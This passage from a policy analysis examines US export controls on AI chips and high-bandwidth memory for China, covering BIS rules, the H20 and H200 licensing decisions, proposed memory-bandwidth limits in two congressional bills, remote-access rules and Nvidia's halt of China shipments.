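Equipment may limit how far that project gets. The December 2024 rule also restricted two kinds of etching tool for through-silicon vias, the vertical wires in an HBM stack. One kind cuts the deep holes, and the other removes silicon from the back of the wafer to expose the ends of the wires. An analysis that AI Frontiers cites found that CXMT probably has enough equipment for HBM production through 2026 or 2027, but will then have trouble expanding or moving to newer generations. The equipment controls could therefore start to matter just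 as CXMT's yields become competitive. *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) cites a report that the company might turn to other kinds of stacked memory because it can't get HBM tools, but it is uncertain whether these can match HBM for inference.

### Proposals to tighten the memory controls

AI Frontiers recommends stricter equipment controls. Japanese and Dutch companies are exempt from parts of the 2024 rules, and the Dutch firm ASML can still sell China some older lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The article calls for a ban on servicing ASML's machines in China and, if diplomacy allows, on selling the remaining models useful for HBM. It also proposes controls on tools for hybrid bonding, a way of joining dies that makes a stack shorter. Huawei's conference design uses hybrid bonding, so these controls would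 no longer be purely precautionary.

Another proposal is to put CXMT on the Entity List, which would require its American suppliers to obtain licenses that are difficult to get. BIS added 140 companies to the list in December 2024 but left CXMT out after lobbying from Japan, whose equipment maker Tokyo Electron gets 45% of its revenue from China. Listing CXMT would be less effective if Japanese companies could keep supplying it, so AI Frontiers suggests persuading Japan to adopt matching restrictions or, as a last resort, revoking Japan's exemption. China could retaliate. According to South Korean media reports that 林 cites, Beijing is drafting export controls on a wafer-bonding technology that Samsung and SK Hynix recently licensed from the Chinese memory maker YMTC.

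The article also recommends that future controls take effect with as little notice as possible to prevent another round of stockpiling, even if this means less agreement with allies. To limit diversion, it recommends that BIS warn chipmakers and packaging companies to look out for orders in which advanced HBM would be easy to remove from the finished chip. Packaging companies are well placed to notice such orders because they see both the processor and the memory before anything leaves for China. The article also recommends rewards for whistleblowers and a $303 million budget for BIS, a 60% increase. However, warnings would leave the exclusion for co-packaged HBM in place, and closing it would require controlling chips based on the HBM they contain.

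## Adding memory bandwidth to the limits on chips

In April 2025, IFP proposed two ways to control chips like the H20. Under the first, BIS would require a license for any AI chip that is designed or marketed for data centers and packaged with HBM that would need a license on its own. Under the second, BIS would add a memory bandwidth limit to the existing limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density.

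The first option would close the gap in the HBM rule directly, and BIS could reuse its existing definitions. It would cover the H20 but also much slower chips, since a single stack of HBM3, with 819 GB/s, would be enough to bring a chip under the rule. It would not cover chips that get their bandwidth from other types of memory, such as the GDDR on graphics cards, which sits outside the package.

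A bandwidth limit would apply to any kind of DRAM, and IFP notes that BIS could easily update it. Which chips it would allow depends on where it is set. A limit of 1,400 GB/s, the figure in two bills in Congress, would allow a chip with one stack of HBM3 or HBM3E but not two. Buyers could also get around a per-chip limit by using more chips with less bandwidth each.

One rule already uses the presence of HBM as a criterion, though for a different purpose. Since January 2025, foundries, which make chips for other companies, have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is an upper-tier data center chip. One way to overcome the presumption is to show that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. That limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, but only for packages without HBM. BIS thus treats HBM as a sign that a chip is meant for AI, whatever its speed.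 In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The April 2025 letter and its reversal

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export the H20 to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It imposed this requirement without changing the control list. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025) quotes Nvidia as saying that the requirement also covered "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips and the rest of the system. AMD's MI308 reportedly came under similar restrictions.

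The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a use that US rules already restricted. IFP had made the same argument. It calculated that to stay below the supercomputer threshold, Chinese companies would have had to spread the 1.3 million H20s they had ordered over about 500 data centers, each with fewer than about 2,700 chips. It thought this was unlikely because AI companies gain so much from putting their chips in one place.

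Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold H20s and related commitments. In July, the administration announced that it would allow H20 sales again. Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy H20s, citing security concerns (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). Khawam thinks Beijing more likely wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and press for better chips.

### A ceiling for lenient review

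In December 2025, the administration went further and announced it would permit sales of the H200, which has 20% more bandwidth than the H20 and nearly seven times its computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS now reviews applications to export a chip from the United States to China case by case if it has a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Applications for chips at or above either figure still face a presumption of denial.

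The bandwidth ceiling affects only whether a chip that BIS already controls for its computing power can get lenient license review. It doesn't determine whether a chip needs a license, so a chip with 7,000 GB/s of bandwidth but a TPP of 2,000 and a low performance density would still be outside the control list.

The rule defines total DRAM bandwidth as the combined bandwidth between a chip and all its DRAM, whether inside the package, like HBM, or outside it, like GDDR. Memory that a chip reaches over a link to other hardware counts toward interconnect bandwidth instead. Exporters must include any DRAM traffic they leave out of one figure in the other, so a designer can't keep it out of both figures by moving the memory to another board. An independent American laboratory must check the figures on a sample of chips before export.

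To qualify for lenient review, exporters must also meet several other conditions, including a cap on volume. The combined TPP of a chip model's exports to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received. Khawam writes that the cap would allow nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent. That many H200s would have slightly more total bandwidth than the million H20s shipped in 2024, and about six times the computing power.

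### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use chips in other countries over the internet. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power this way was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Linked data centers count as one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers, are exempt.

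The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the aim as keeping these companies from using such data centers for the "training or running" of advanced models. But the threshold counts only computing power, so the amount of memory bandwidth it allows depends on the chip:

| Chip | Chips within 12 million TPP | Total memory bandwidth |
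|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 760 | 2.5 million GB/s |
| H200 | about 760 | 3.6 million GB/s |
| H20 | about 5,070 | 20 million GB/s |

With H20s, a data center could thus offer eight times the bandwidth it could with H100s. But the threshold probably doesn't apply to H20s at all. Morrison Foerster lists the controlled items as the two tiers of AI chips, computers containing them and some related products. IFP places the H20 under weaker entries, 3A991 or 4A994, which are not on that list. If that classification still holds, a data center outside the embargoed countries could rent any number of H20s to Chinese companies without a license under this rule.

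### The two bills in Congress

Two bills would make memory bandwidth a reason to require a license. The text in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) covers any chip that reaches one of these limits:

- 1,400 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth
- 1,700 GB/s for the two combined

The bill also has computing limits close to those in the 2023 rule. The H20 is below these limits but has nearly three times the DRAM bandwidth the bill permits. The limits on interconnect make it harder to replace one fast chip with many slower ones, because the slower chips would have to exchange more data.

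Under the GAIN AI Act, a company that wanted to sell covered chips to China would first have to offer them to American customers on the same terms for at least 15 business days and certify that it had no backlog of American orders. The Senate passed the act as part of the annual defense bill, but Congress dropped it from the final version after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to Khawam.

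The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) uses the same three bandwidth limits. It would require the government to notify Congress 30 days before approving a license, giving Congress time to pass a resolution against the sale. The government would have to refuse licenses for the most powerful chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, and six senators introduced theirs in April. In June, the House sponsor, Brian Mast, proposed adding the text to the next defense bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The act was evidently not yet law in mid-November, because it would have terminated existing licenses for sales to China, and Nvidia still had approval for such sales.

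The source of the bills' three limits is less clear. Nvidia's description of the April 2025 letter gives no figures and refers only to the H20's bandwidth. The H20 has 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 900 GB/s on its links to other chips, so the limits don't simply restate its specifications. But in August 2025 Reuters described 1.4 TB/s as a threshold set by the April restrictions, so the letter is a likely source for at least the first limit.

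### Chips designed around a limit

Nvidia has already built a chip with memory bandwidth just below 1,400 GB/s. Reuters put the bandwidth of the RTX Pro 6000D, an inference chip for China that uses GDDR, at 1,398 GB/s. The card's standard connection to its host computer adds about 128 GB/s, so the total is still well below the combined limit of 1,700 GB/s. IFP's first option would not cover the chip either, because the chip contains no HBM.

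Limits encourage chipmakers to redesign their chips to comply, but the redesigned chip in this case, the RTX Pro 6000D, has 65% less bandwidth than the H20. It would need 50 milliseconds to read the 70 GB of weights in the step-time example, so a single user would get at most 20 tokens per second, compared with 57 on the H20. Three of these chips would have slightly more bandwidth than one H20, but they would have to exchange data over much slower links.

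The AI OVERWATCH Act is meant to discourage such redesigns. The government would have to refuse licenses for any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, that reaches the act's lower computing limits. This provision doesn't cover bandwidth, so a new chip with the H20's low computing power and even faster memory would need a license and a notice to Congress, but the government could still approve it.

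Chips that keep the model's weights in on-chip memory (SRAM) are a more basic problem, because the definition counts only DRAM. Groq's first chip has 230 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 80 TB/s and no external DRAM, so its total DRAM bandwidth is zero. But holding a 70 GB model would take about 305 of these chips. Each chip also performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 6,000, above the existing limit. A designer would have to cut its computing power by at least 60% to avoid the controls.

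Such a chip could still be good at serving a few users quickly, since that takes little arithmetic. Lawmakers could not close the gap just by counting SRAM bandwidth, because the rule would then also cover ordinary processors, which have small, very fast on-chip memories. They would need a second condition, such as a minimum SRAM capacity.

### Arguments for and against a bandwidth limit

The main argument for a limit on memory bandwidth is that inference now helps build better models. As IFP notes, developers use it to generate synthetic training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Reasoning models also give better answers when they can generate more text. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the Biden administration "did not finish the job"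 when it restricted HBM but not the H20.

The argument is sound, but it proves less about the H20 than its supporters suggest. A developer can generate synthetic data and practice attempts in large batches because nobody is waiting for them, and the H20's low computing power holds it back most on large batches. The chip is better suited to long chains of reasoning, where decode tends to stay limited by memory bandwidth. A bandwidth limit would therefore restrict some of the work that feeds AI development much more than the rest.

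Nvidia's most immediate objection is lost revenue. Supporters of the controls reply that it could use the same manufacturing capacity to make chips for other customers. In Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argues that demand for Nvidia's chips has far exceeded its manufacturer's capacity since 2022, so sales to China would have come at the expense of customers elsewhere. Nvidia counters that "selling H20 has no impact on our ability to supply other Nvidia products." That is hard to believe if the chips use the same components and factories, as Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says they do. It is even harder to believe during the current memory shortage, because every H20 needs HBM that could go into another chip. But shifting capacity to other customers doesn't recover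 Nvidia's losses on chips it has already built for China, which accounted for much of the $5.5 billion.

Trump administration officials have put more weight on keeping China dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack". David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, argued that strict controls had helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gain customers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

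Beijing's behavior is evidence against this strategy. It discouraged purchases of the H20, and when it approved H200 imports it reportedly required companies to buy Chinese chips as well. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said the purpose of importing was "to catch up better". Sacks could reply that Beijing had already learned from earlier controls not to rely on American suppliers, which is probably partly true. As Chinese chips improve, both the dependence argument and the case for a limit get weaker. If Huawei can make its 950DT in large numbers, Chinese buyers will have a domestic chip with the H20's bandwidth.

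Another objection is that a limit would affect products that have little to do with large AI systems. Nvidia said the GAIN AI Act would "restrict competition worldwide in any industry that uses mainstream computing chips". The bandwidth limit would affect few gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 5090 exceeds it, with 1,792 GB/s, but the next model down, the RTX 5080, has 960. Nvidia also sells a version of the 5090 in China with 1,344 GB/s, just below the limit. The act's computing limits would probably affect more gaming cards, because its definition has no exception for chips not meant for data centers. The AI OVERWATCH Act has such an exception, which largely answers this objection but would give sellers a reason to market a data center chip as something else.

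Software could also make any fixed limit outdated. Latent attention and speculative decoding shift the bottleneck toward computing power, which the existing rules already limit. But longer contexts shift it back toward memory, so software changes are a better argument for updating the limit regularly than for not having one. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make such updates difficult, because BIS could not change the Act's numbers until two years after the administration sent Congress a required strategy on AI competition with China.

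### What China can buy now

As of early December 2026, Nvidia is not shipping AI chips to China, even though the US government permits some sales. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, announced the halt on November 17 (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Jensen Huang had resigned as CEO five days earlier (PBS News, *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO*, 2026). Harvey Jones, the new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

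Few H200s seem to have reached mainland China before that. By July, the United States had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). China let in the first chips for ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American license reportedly allowed up to 100,000 H200s, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

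The halt appears to include the H20, although Technopolis News mentions only the H200. Chinese companies can still buy domestic chips such as Huawei's Ascend series, use the H20s they already have and rent chips abroad within the new threshold. The November rule has also made it harder to get chips into some of the likely rental locations. It requires a license to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American companies that meet its reporting requirements.
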